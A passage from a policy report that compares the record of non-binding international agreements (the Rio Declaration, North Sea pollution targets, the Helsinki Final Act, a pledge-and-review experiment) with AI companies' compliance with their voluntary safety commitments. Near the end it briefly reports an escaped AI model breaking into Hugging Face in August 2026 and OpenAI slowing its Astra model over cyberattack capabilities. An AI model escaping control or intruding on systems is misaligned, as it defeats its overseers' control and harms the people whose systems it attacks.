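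An agreement can be strong in legal force but weak in how much it requires, or the reverse. The 1992 climate convention, for instance, was binding but required little of the countries that joined. The Seoul promise to hold back an AI model whose risks are too high isn't binding, but it could require a lot if a company ever had to act on it.

The Rio Declaration was weak on all three, so its record alone can't show which weakness limited its effect. Answering that requires comparison with cases that were weak on some of the three but not others.

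Guzman argues in *Design of International Agreements* that a treaty makes a promise more credible than soft law does, but that leaving out monitoring and dispute settlement makes it less credible, because those procedures identify and publicise violations. On this reasoning, legal form and review can partly substitute for each other, and a declaration with a good review could be as credible as a treaty with none.

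### Whether treaties do better

In 2022, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the first systematic review of what treaties achieve, by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and other researchers. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, according to Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*. About 82 of these gave their results in enough detail to pool.

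The studies measured very different things, from trade to child labour, so the researchers converted the results to a common statistical scale and compared six policy fields. According to Poirier and Hoffman's summary in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, only treaties on trade and finance had measurable intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did not. Two of the largest intended effects on social outcomes came from a trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which was associated with less child labour and easier migration to new member countries.

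The environmental treaties were binding, but the researchers could detect no effect from them as a group. This weakens the case that legal force would have made the Rio Declaration effective. Some of the treaties may still have worked. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many have not been studied rigorously enough to show a benefit, and an average can hide individual successes such as the Montreal Protocol on ozone.

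The researchers also looked at four design features of treaties outside trade and finance:

- **enforcement**, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body;
- **complaint** mechanisms;
- **oversight** mechanisms;
- **transparency** mechanisms.

Only enforcement was associated with better results. This is awkward for people who want to improve reviews, because reviews consist mostly of complaints, oversight and transparency.

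The study doesn't restore the case for legal force, though, because it tests the effect of enforcement. It compares binding treaties that threaten governments with penalties to binding treaties that don't. It includes no non-binding declarations, so it can't show how much the Rio Declaration lost by being non-binding.

Another result suggests that legal force may matter less than lawyers assume. Researchers found larger effects when they measured from the signing of a treaty than from its ratification or entry into force, although a treaty normally binds a state only at the later stages. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing directly change what governments regard as normal. If so, a non-binding text might have some of the same influence. But governments may also change their laws early because they expect the treaty to bind them, in which case legal force would explain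 part of the effect.

### States choose their treaties

All these results depend on comparing countries that joined a treaty with countries that did not, or with the same countries before they joined. Countries choose which treaties to join, and this can distort the comparison in either direction.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten countries already plan to cut a pollutant by 20% and ten others plan to do nothing. A treaty then requires a 20% cut, and only the first ten join. Ten years later, the members' pollution has fallen by 20% and the others' has not changed, so the treaty seems to have worked even though it made no difference.

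If governments with poor records join a treaty to protect themselves from criticism, and their records stay poor, the treaty will seem useless or even harmful. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, an analysis of child mortality and vaccination rates, describes this pattern for human rights treaties. It points out that many countries join sincerely, while others ratify "with no intention of keeping their commitments", for example to gain admission to an international organisation.

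The Convention on the Rights of the Child shows how hard it is to get a firm answer. Poirier and Hoffman report that it was associated with more harmful effects than any other treaty, including an increase in child labour. But an earlier analysis by the political scientist Beth Simmons found some weak evidence that ratifying it raised measles vaccination, and no significant effect on vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Almost every country ratified the convention, most within a few years, so researchers have few non-members for comparison.

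Selection may also make enforcement look more effective than it is, because governments accept penalties more readily when they expect to comply. Under a trade treaty, a country that loses access to a market can easily retaliate by closing its own, so adding a penalty clause to an environmental treaty would not necessarily make it work like a trade treaty. Still, the finding fits the argument of Downs and colleagues that demanding agreements need stronger penalties, and the selection problem does not show that enforcement is useless.

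The first prediction therefore has little support. Binding environmental agreements have not clearly done better than Rio, but the evidence is too rough to show that they did equally badly.

### The North Sea targets

The second prediction is easier to test, because a single success counts against it. The best candidate for such a success is a series of ministerial conferences on pollution in the North Sea.

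The countries around the North Sea already had binding conventions on marine pollution, but they added a non-binding process because it seemed likely to be faster. By the early 1980s some of them were dissatisfied with how little the responsible international bodies had achieved, partly because those bodies covered much wider areas. Ministers met in Bremen in 1984 for what they first expected to be a single conference. According to the North Sea Conference's own history, they then accepted a British invitation to meet again and review how well they had carried out their decisions.

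At the second meeting, in London in November 1987, eight governments and the European Commission's member for the environment set numerical targets. In the North Sea Conference's *Ministerial Declaration* (1987), they aimed for reductions "of the order of 50%" between 1985 and 1995 in the total quantity of toxic, long-lasting substances reaching the sea through rivers and estuaries, and in phosphorus and nitrogen in areas where these nutrients were likely to cause pollution. Both nutrients feed algae, and when large masses of algae decay, they can use up the oxygen in the water and kill fish.

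The ministers also promised to draw up national plans, monitor what entered the sea and report the results. They scheduled a review conference for early 1990 and set precise deadlines for some other practices. For example, they would cut the burning of waste at sea by at least 65% by the start of 1991 and stop it by the end of 1994.

At the 1990 North Sea Conference in The Hague, ministers made the target for toxic substances harder to evade. Their *Third North Sea Ministerial Declaration* applied the 50% cut to each of 36 listed substances, whereas a 50% cut in the total could come entirely from the substances that are cheapest to reduce. They set a target of 70% for mercury, cadmium, lead and dioxins, and in 1993 added a group of chemicals that mostly come from burning fuel.

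Governments did not meet all of these targets by 1995. At that year's conference, they extended the deadline for the toxic substances to 2000 and replaced the deadline for nutrients with "as soon as possible".

### What the North Sea states achieved

The North Sea Conference's *Progress Report* (2002) compares 1985 with 1999 or 2000, so it shows what governments had done by the extended deadline. By then nine states were taking part, including Switzerland, whose rivers drain into the North Sea through the Rhine.

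The results for toxic substances were mostly good. All nine states had cut mercury, lead and cadmium by at least half, in both air and water. All nine also reached the stricter 70% target for lead, and eight reached it for cadmium. Eight reached it for mercury, and the ninth reported 64%. Governments did less well on copper, zinc and nickel. Copper was a particular problem because boat owners use it in paint that keeps algae and barnacles off hulls.

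Every state at least halved the sale or release of DDT and two other pesticides. Six or seven of the nine states did so for most of the other pesticides. Only four reached the 50% target for tributyltin, another ingredient of hull paint, and progress on dioxins was hard to judge because nobody could reliably measure them in 1985.

The results for nutrients were much more uneven. The North Sea Conference gives these reductions at source between 1985 and 2000, for areas draining into waters with a nutrient problem:

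| Country | Phosphorus | Nitrogen |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 58% | 19% |
| Denmark | 73% | 43% |
| Germany | 66% | 38% |
| Netherlands | 63% | 44% |
| Norway | 57% | 32% |
| Sweden | 33% | 44% |
| Switzerland | 61% | 16% |

Six of the seven countries met the phosphorus target, but none met the nitrogen target. France didn't supply enough information to assess its progress. Britain had identified no problem areas in its waters, so it had no nutrient target.

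The difference between the two columns is the most useful evidence in this case. The targets for phosphorus and nitrogen were both non-binding and appeared in the same sentence of one declaration, with the same percentage, deadline and reviews, so legal force and the design of the review can't explain why governments met one target and missed the other.

The sources of the pollution can explain why phosphorus fell more than nitrogen. Much of the phosphorus came from sewage and industry, and governments could reduce it by building better treatment works and getting manufacturers to take phosphates out of detergents. German sewage works cut their phosphorus from about 46,900 tonnes a year to 8,100. Most of the nitrogen came from farmland, so it could not be filtered out at a pipe. Nitrogen from such scattered sources fell by only 16% in Germany and rose by 15% in Belgium. To reduce it further,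 governments would have had to change how large numbers of farmers used fertiliser and manure.

The voluntary target for nutrients was missed, but binding law did not solve the problem quickly either. In 1991 the European Community adopted two directives, on nitrates from farming and on urban waste water. Ten years later, most member states still had "major delays and shortcomings" in carrying them out. At the end of 1998, 37 of the EU's 527 largest cities were discharging all their sewage untreated, and the European Commission lacked complete information on another 134.

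### What the progress reports did

Governments compiled reports on their progress before each conference, which gave ministers a specific list of failures to discuss. The 2002 report lists the states that missed a target and the substances involved, and identifies France as the state whose information was insufficient. The Commission on Sustainable Development never made comparisons like these.

The reports also revealed measurement problems. In 1995 governments had used such different methods that nobody could properly compare their results. Officials then designed a common system, in which each government was supposed to give figures for every significant source of each substance in 1985 and in 1999 or 2000. Only a few managed this, and many had no good data for 1985. Most countries estimated pollution at its source, while Britain mainly measured what its rivers carried to the sea. For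 pesticides, most governments reported sales figures, which show how much farmers bought but not how much reached the water.

The choice of which sources to count could decide whether a country met the target, and a government that left out an awkward source could look better than one that counted everything. Germany reported a 41% reduction in nickel, below the target, but its figure included nickel in groundwater, much of which occurs naturally. Without groundwater, the reduction would have been 52%, enough to meet the target.

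Two ways of measuring the same pollution sometimes gave opposite results. Norway reported a 32% fall in nitrogen at source, but the amount its rivers carried to the sea rose from about 21,000 tonnes to 23,200. Sweden's figures diverged similarly. Neither government necessarily misreported, because rainfall affects how much a river carries, the two measures cover different areas, and nitrogen can remain in groundwater for decades (up to 30 years in the Elbe basin). But someone who read only the source figures would have thought that less nitrogen was already reaching the sea.

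### How much the targets caused

In the 2002 report, government officials had "no doubt" that the 50% and 70% targets had been "an important stimulus" for the reductions, but they were judging targets that their own governments had set. A large part of the fall in lead came from the decline of leaded petrol. The 1987 declaration encouraged unleaded petrol, but governments also had reasons unrelated to the sea to phase out lead, such as its effects on children.

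Britain had no commitment on nutrients, yet its phosphorus fell by about 43%, while its nitrogen showed little underlying change. The six states that met the phosphorus target cut theirs by 57–73%, but Sweden, which also had the commitment, did worse than Britain. If Britain shows what would have happened without a commitment, the target added roughly 14–30 percentage points in the six states. The comparison is weak because Britain used a different measurement method and may have differed in other ways.

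Binding law also produced some of the results. Discharges of drilling waste containing oil-based mud stopped after a 1992 international decision took full effect in 1996. This helped cut the oil discharged by North Sea platforms to less than a third of its 1985 level. Ministers had asked for stricter rules on this waste in their 1987 declaration, so the non-binding process seems to have set the direction before a treaty body made the rule.

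*Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms* (Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad, 2006) compares efforts to protect the North Sea with efforts on air pollution and fisheries subsidies. It confirms that states adopt ambitious norms more easily in non-binding institutions than in binding ones. The usual explanation is that soft law avoids ratification and lets governments ignore the cost of complying. Skjærseth and colleagues think the flexibility of soft law matters more. The North Sea conferences gave governments some flexibility. Britain, for example, was exempt from the nutrient targets.

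The second prediction fails even on a cautious reading. The North Sea declarations were no more binding than the Rio Declaration, yet governments met many of the targets in them. It remains uncertain how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

### The Helsinki Final Act

The Helsinki Final Act is a harder case, because it dealt with how governments treat their own citizens, and some of the governments that signed it did not want to change. Thirty-five states signed it on 1 August 1975, including the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every country in Europe. They confirmed that it was not a treaty by stating in the text that it could not go on the UN's register of treaties.

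The Soviet government mainly wanted acceptance of Europe's post-war borders. In return, it agreed to a principle on respect for human rights and to a section on practical matters such as reuniting families and improving conditions for foreign journalists. The signatories also agreed to publish the text at home and to meet in Belgrade in 1977 to discuss how they had carried it out.

Those last two promises turned out to be important. Soviet newspapers printed the whole text, so citizens could read what their government had agreed to. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and a few other dissidents founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to monitor compliance. Others started groups in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia, and the Czechoslovak dissidents who launched Charter 77 also cited the Final Act.

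The groups used the review meetings in roughly this way:

1. Citizens told a group about a violation, such as a refusal to let someone join relatives abroad.
2. The group checked the case as well as it could, wrote a report and passed it to Western embassies and journalists.
3. Western officials collected the reports. The US Congress had set up a commission for this purpose in 1976.
4. Delegates raised the cases at the next meeting, in front of the government responsible.

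At Belgrade, from October 1977 to March 1978, the American delegation named individual victims, which many diplomats considered bad manners. The meeting ended with a short document with nothing new on human rights. By then the Soviet authorities had arrested Orlov, and in May 1978 a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in internal exile.

The Madrid meeting lasted from November 1980 to September 1983, overlapping with the Soviet war in Afghanistan and martial law in Poland. More Western governments were now willing to name those they accused. The final document included some new commitments and scheduled further meetings of experts on human rights and on contacts between people. But the Moscow group had dissolved itself in September 1982, when only three of its members in the country were still free.

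The Vienna meeting, from November 1986 to January 1989, produced much stronger results. Governments agreed that people had a right to monitor how their states carried out the Helsinki promises. They also set up a procedure that let any state raise a human rights case with another and expect an answer. During the meeting, the Soviet Union released hundreds of political prisoners and stopped jamming foreign radio stations.

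### How much Helsinki caused

The political scientist Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the Final Act helped bring down communist rule. In his account, the text gave dissidents a standard that their leaders had signed, and the meetings gave foreign governments a reason to keep asking about it. The historian Sarah Snyder, in *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* (2011), also stresses the network of activists, officials and diplomats that formed around the process.

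There are good reasons to doubt that the Act caused so much. In its first decade, the Soviet government responded to the monitoring groups mainly by imprisoning their members. It allowed about 51,000 Jews to emigrate in 1979 but fewer than 1,000 in 1986. The Act's text was the same in both years, so relations with the West and decisions in Moscow seem to have mattered more. The large improvements came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, with a failing economy and his own reasons for reform. Western governments also had other forms of pressure, such as a 1974 US law that tied trade benefits for communist countries to freedom of emigration.

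Defenders can answer that the Helsinki process helped determine what a Soviet leader had to do if he wanted better relations with the West. At Vienna, the Soviet Union proposed to host a later human rights conference in Moscow. Western governments withheld agreement while they pressed it to release prisoners and allow more emigration. They could do this because the monitoring groups had spent a decade documenting who the prisoners were. This makes it plausible that the process had some effect in the late 1980s, but it doesn't show that the process would have achieved much under a leader who didn't care what the West thought.

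Helsinki also shows that a review can do harm. People went to prison for supplying the information that made the meetings worthwhile.

### A laboratory test of pledge and review

Historical cases differ in too many ways to show what a review adds by itself. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested this directly. They designed a game to resemble the Paris Agreement on climate change, under which countries set their own targets and then review each other's progress. The players were 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in 39 groups of five.

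Each player had 20 poker chips: five black ones worth 10 cents each and 15 red ones worth €1 each. Players could keep their chips or contribute them to the group. Each contributed chip paid 5 cents to each of the five players. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, a catastrophe was certain, and every player would lose €20. Each chip above 50 lowered the probability of catastrophe by two percentage points, so it reached zero if the players contributed all 100.

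This puts players in the same position as countries that would all gain from restraint but would each prefer that the others exercise it. Once a group has contributed 50 chips, each additional red chip gives every player 5 cents and cuts the risk of losing €20 by two percentage points, which is worth another 40 cents on average. The group gains 5 × €0.45 = €2.25 from a chip worth €1, but the player who gives it up gets back only 45 cents and does better by keeping it. Each player would finish with €24 if everyone contributed everything, and with €14.50 if everyone contributed nothing.

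The game had four steps. Players proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target. Each player then pledged a number of chips. Finally, they contributed in two rounds. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding, and players could see each other's choices after each step.

Barrett and Dannenberg compared four versions of the game, one of which had no review. In the other three, players graded each other from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), and the whole group saw each player's average grade. They graded after the pledges in one version, between the two rounds of contributions in another, and after all the contributions in the third. The grades did not affect how much money anyone received.

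Reviews made players promise more. Groups set significantly higher targets when the review came right after the pledges or at the very end, and they pledged somewhat more in all three versions with a review. The effect on contributions was smaller and less certain. It was largest when the review came at the end, with groups contributing 19% more than those with no review. The average risk of catastrophe was 62% in these groups, compared with 84% in groups with no review. That would be a useful reduction, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In every version, players contributed less than they had pledged and pledged less than the target required.

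The experiment had only about ten groups in each version, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Contributions also varied widely between groups, even within the same version. When there was a review at the end, one group contributed 25 chips and another 95.

The players took the grading seriously. When they graded before anyone had contributed, they rewarded large pledges, since they had nothing else to judge. When they graded halfway through, only contributions affected the grades. When they graded at the end, if two players had contributed the same amount, the one who had pledged more got a worse grade. Players recognised broken promises and disapproved of them, but the prospect of disapproval did not reliably make people keep their pledges.

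The six least successful groups had an average of 1.66 players who contributed five chips or fewer in the first round, compared with 0.09 in the 11 most successful. One or two such players could ruin a group, partly because others then cut their own contributions. This suggests that a review exposing one AI company's failure could discourage the others unless that company also faces consequences.

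The experiment tested only the effect of adding an explicit judgement, because players saw all the pledges and contributions even in the version with no review. In the Rio process nobody had comparable figures, and a review that supplies missing information could do more than Barrett and Dannenberg found. But cooperation is harder among real governments, because there are many more than five of them and they measure their promises in different ways. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that reviews did harm and recommend combining them with other measures.

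### Which differences the evidence can separate

The North Sea and Helsinki processes differed from Rio in several ways at once.

| | Rio | North Sea | Helsinki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Few numbers; none in the principles | Percentages, named substances and dates | General principles with some practical promises |
| Major reviews | After 5, 10 and 20 years | Usually every two to five years | Three long meetings between 1977 and 1989 |
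| Information | Voluntary national reports | Governments' own figures, on a partly common system | Reports by citizens' groups and foreign governments |
| Parties | More than 178 governments | Eight or nine states and the European Commission | 35 states |
| Cost of complying | High for aid and consumption | Moderate for phosphorus, high for nitrogen | High for communist governments |

Cost is the easiest of these factors to isolate, because phosphorus and nitrogen can be compared. The fall in aid after Rio also supports the conclusion that cost matters, since aid was measured well and governments still cut it when they no longer wanted to pay.

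The evidence also supports a fairly firm conclusion that a promise can do well without legal force, as the cuts in mercury and lead suggest, and that a binding rule can fail, as the two European directives did for at least ten years. Whether legal force helps when everything else is equal remains open, though it may well have helped with oil-based drilling mud.

Independent information was evidently not essential in the North Sea, where governments mostly reported on themselves and some admitted missing their targets. It was essential in the Soviet Union, because the government denied violating anyone's rights. How much a review needs outsiders probably depends on how much the parties have to hide, and the North Sea governments had less at stake than a government that was imprisoning its critics.

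The effects of precise targets, frequent reviews and a small membership are much harder to separate. The North Sea process had all three, and any of them might explain its better results. The three may also depend on each other, because a small group can agree on exact percentages more easily than 178 governments. Poirier and Hoffman found some evidence that treaties have less effect as the number of negotiating countries grows, perhaps because negotiators weaken the text until everyone can accept it. But countries in a small group may already have been more alike and more willing to act before they met. The North Sea states were also rich, had competent administrations and mostly belonged to the European Community, which could turn some of their promises into law.

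The Seoul commitments, with 20 companies, are closer in size to the North Sea process than to Rio, but they lack the North Sea process's common targets and shared starting year. Each company sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk, so two companies could release equally dangerous models and only one would have broken its promise. This is a more serious form of the German nickel problem, because a company chooses its target as well as the method of measurement.

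The North Sea results also suggest a way to make the most expensive AI promise easier to keep. Governments met the phosphorus target largely because treatment works let them cut pollution without asking people to produce less sewage. The AI equivalent would be safeguards good enough to make a dangerous model safe to release. A company with such safeguards can keep its promise and still sell the model. Without them, its promise is more like the nitrogen target, because keeping it means giving up the revenue.

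## Whether AI companies have kept their commitments

The leading AI companies have mostly kept their promises to publish documents, but several of them have weakened their promises to stop developing or releasing dangerous models. There is better evidence about what the companies have published than about how they behave, because outsiders mainly see what the companies choose to show them.

### Scores on the White House commitments

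Wang and colleagues published the most thorough check of the White House commitments in August 2025. They asked 30 yes-or-no questions about each of 16 companies. Two of the researchers answered each question separately, giving a source and a quotation, and they agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (76%). The whole team discussed the rest. A company got a point only if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question asked. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis did not count.

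The average score was 53%, with a wide spread:

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

OpenAI passed 25 of the 30 tests and Apple passed four. But Apple joined in July 2024, so it had about five months to show results, while the others had at least fifteen.

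All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would want to advertise anyway. None showed that it had supported efforts to help citizens understand the technology. Only Google and Inflection documented that they empower their trust and safety teams. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because they had agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models.

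The commitment on labelling AI-generated audio and images had the highest average, at 92%. Companies that make no audio or image models got the points automatically, which raised the average. Four of the 30 questions were about labelling, so this could add up to 13 percentage points to a company's overall score. But the eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment.

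The lowest average was 17%, for protecting model weights from theft. Eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each passed two of the three tests, and nobody passed all three. (The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9%, but its own counts fit the 17% in its abstract.)

### What the scores cannot show

A zero may only mean that a company did not disclose what it does. Companies have a good reason to withhold details of their weight security, since those details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept that full disclosure here could be harmful, but they also point out that at least one company passed each of the three tests, so the others could probably disclose more than they do.

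A point can also be misleading. Meta got one for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes some child abuse material impossible to detect. The commitment to "protecting children" doesn't specify what would be enough, so for consistency Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct undermined them.

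The scores also can't show how much the pledges changed the companies' behavior. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. Two extra months are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, this matches the pattern Downs and colleagues found in treaties, where parties tend to join agreements they already expect to keep.

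To measure the pledge's effect, a researcher would need scores from before it, which nobody has published. If a company had passed 22 of the tests in June 2023 and 25 at the end of 2024, the pledge could have accounted for at most three additional passes, and perhaps none, because public pressure on AI companies was also growing.

### How many companies published a safety framework

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check because it had a deadline, the opening of the Paris summit on 10 February 2025. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes a civil-society tracker of the results that came out after that date. The watchdog group behind the tracker, The Midas Project (2025), announced on 19 February that most of the 16 original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the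 promise.

That test is demanding, since a company could publish a framework and still fail by leaving something out. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made a simpler count. By March 2025, it had found frameworks from twelve companies (METR, 2025). Ten were original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined the commitments only in February 2025.

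The total was still twelve in December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories as having published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM summarised its existing practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as the kind of framework the companies promised.

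Twelve of the 20 signatories, or 60%, kept the promise in the Seoul text that is easiest to check, at least in the sense that they published something. None of the other eight is a leading American company, but they include Mistral, Europe's leading AI developer, and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), one of China's leading developers. Neither had published a framework by 3 June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

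METR's count of companies with published frameworks did not rise between March and December 2025. If missing the deadline had done companies much harm, at least one of those that missed it would probably have published a framework to stop the criticism.

### What the frameworks leave out

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks. All twelve had safeguards for released models, some arrangement for accountability and a policy on updates. The other six elements were less common:

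| Element | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

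Only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all nine elements. They were also the only companies with both thresholds and conditions for halting development as well as deployment, which are central to the Seoul promise. By this stricter test, 6 of the 20 signatories complied, rather than 12. Even that count may be too high, because METR recorded whether a framework contained an element, not whether the element was any good.

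*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the quality of twelve frameworks and gave them low marks. A company that copied the best practice from each would score only 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The assessment found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. It also concluded that companies could do much better right away, since at least one of them already followed each of the practices behind the 54% score.

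The frameworks also set very different thresholds for harm. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI is concerned with malicious uses that could cause more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

The Institute's reviewers consider xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding", although they are low enough to make xAI look stricter. The framework doesn't specify who at xAI decides what to do when a model crosses a threshold, and it has no procedure linking a crossing to a decision about release, so nobody has to act on one.

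### Companies that signed and companies that did not

The Institute's index is the broadest of the 2026 scorecards. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on the evidence for 37 indicators, in areas from risk testing to protection for whistleblowers. An A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. The index includes two companies that never made the Seoul commitments, so it allows a rough comparison:

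| Company | Score | Signed in Seoul or later | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Yes | No |

The seven signatories average 1.45 and the two non-signatories 0.67, but the difference comes entirely from the four large American companies at the top. Z.ai and Mistral, which signed but published no framework, average 0.61, slightly less than the non-signatories. The closest match between a signatory and a non-signatory is Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Both are Chinese developers without a framework, and their scores are almost identical.

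The sample is very small, and the comparison has other problems. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have signed a separate Chinese set of safety commitments, so they have made pledges too. The index also gives credit for signing the Seoul commitments and for having a framework, which builds some of the signatories' apparent advantage into the score. The Future of Life Institute is a campaigning organisation that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, although it left the grading to its panel.

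OpenAI, Anthropic and Google take the top three places in both this index and the study by Wang and colleagues. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because a company that writes more about safety would tend to do better on both. The index also uses news reports and a survey, but it still depends mostly on what companies disclose, and the Institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor practice from poor transparency.

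### Late and missing safety reports

Companies also promised to report on what their new models can do and how they tested them. Wang and colleagues gave high marks for parts of this commitment, but their evidence ends in 2024, and in 2025 several reports were late or missing:

- Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a short safety document about three weeks later. Dozens of British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments.
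- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with no separate safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety document in August.

It is hard to say how many of these were breaches. The White House text covered only models more powerful than the leading existing models, so OpenAI had an argument for leaving out GPT-4.1. Google could argue that an experimental release was not a full one. Both arguments depend on definitions that the companies apply to themselves.

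A safety report is meant to let outsiders object to a release, so a delay of a few weeks can matter. People had been using Google's model for weeks by the time the company published its document. The equivalent under Principle 17 of the Rio Declaration would be an impact assessment published after construction had begun.

The week it released GPT-4.1, OpenAI promised to add "Safeguards Reports" on its protective measures and planned to publish them with each new model, according to The Decoder. The announcement came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

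Testing can also come too late for a company's own use of a model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". None of the other companies disclosed how their outside tests were timed relative to internal use, so OpenAI may be no worse than the rest.

### How companies revised their frameworks

The Seoul text allows companies to change their frameworks if they explain why, and they have often done so. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, four from September 2023 to May 2025 and five since February 2026. The number of versions doesn't show whether the policy got stricter or looser. The most useful way to judge that is to look at what each company would do if it couldn't make a model safe.

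**OpenAI** published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. It concentrates on three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of them needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

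OpenAI also added a clause under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). Critics objected to this clause and to OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it revised the framework to focus on the risks that matter most, strengthen the standard for reducing them and give clearer guidance on how it makes decisions.

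According to The Decoder, any adjustment under the clause must not raise the overall level of risk. But a company could meet this condition just when it most wanted to relax its standards. Once a rival has released a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks, a second such model may add little to the total danger, because attackers can already use the first.

**Anthropic** made the clearest change in February 2026, when it dropped its unconditional promise on risk, citing its competitors. One of the Institute's reviewers thought this "retreat" had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The reviewers still gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade of the nine, partly because it is the most detailed and includes outside review of the company's risk reports.

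**Google DeepMind** has broadened its framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, updates extended it to manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and risks from models used inside the company. The April 2026 version also has a lower set of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. But one reviewer concluded that the company had in effect voided earlier versions' promises to pause. Google DeepMind's argument resembles Anthropic's. In February 2025, the company warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because some safeguards do little for society unless everyone uses them.

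The reviewers thought Meta had done the same. In its 2025 framework, Meta plainly promised to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and the company couldn't reduce the risk. The April 2026 version gives more detail on how Meta identifies threats and covers loss of control over AI systems for the first time, but the reviewers thought it was weaker on pausing.

Calling a commitment "weaker" is partly a matter of judgement, and the reviewers want companies to make stronger promises. But for OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies' own words support the reviewers. By the Institute's account, in all four cases the company became more thorough about identifying and testing for danger but less definite about stopping. Governments similarly created institutions and wrote plans after Rio but resisted limits on consumption.

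Four companies have loosened the same kind of promise, and at least three of them refer to their competitors, so competition explains the change better than anything they have learned about the risks. Competition also explains what they now say about a pause. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that the head of Google DeepMind would support a pause. But each would require several companies, in countries including the United States and China, to stop at the same time and on the same terms, which others could verify.

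### OpenAI's slowdown over Astra

OpenAI faced a real test of its framework in August 2026, when two separate events led it to slow down: the Hugging Face break-in by an escaped model, and test results for Astra, an upcoming model that OpenAI says had no part in the break-in.

The decision about Astra is better evidence than the response to the break-in, because it didn't follow any known harm that Astra had caused. It went roughly like this:

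1. OpenAI tested Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level.
2. It paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, and slowed Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required this.
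3. On 18 August it announced that it had paused about two weeks of training intended to prepare models for release, and had put its largest training run on hold.
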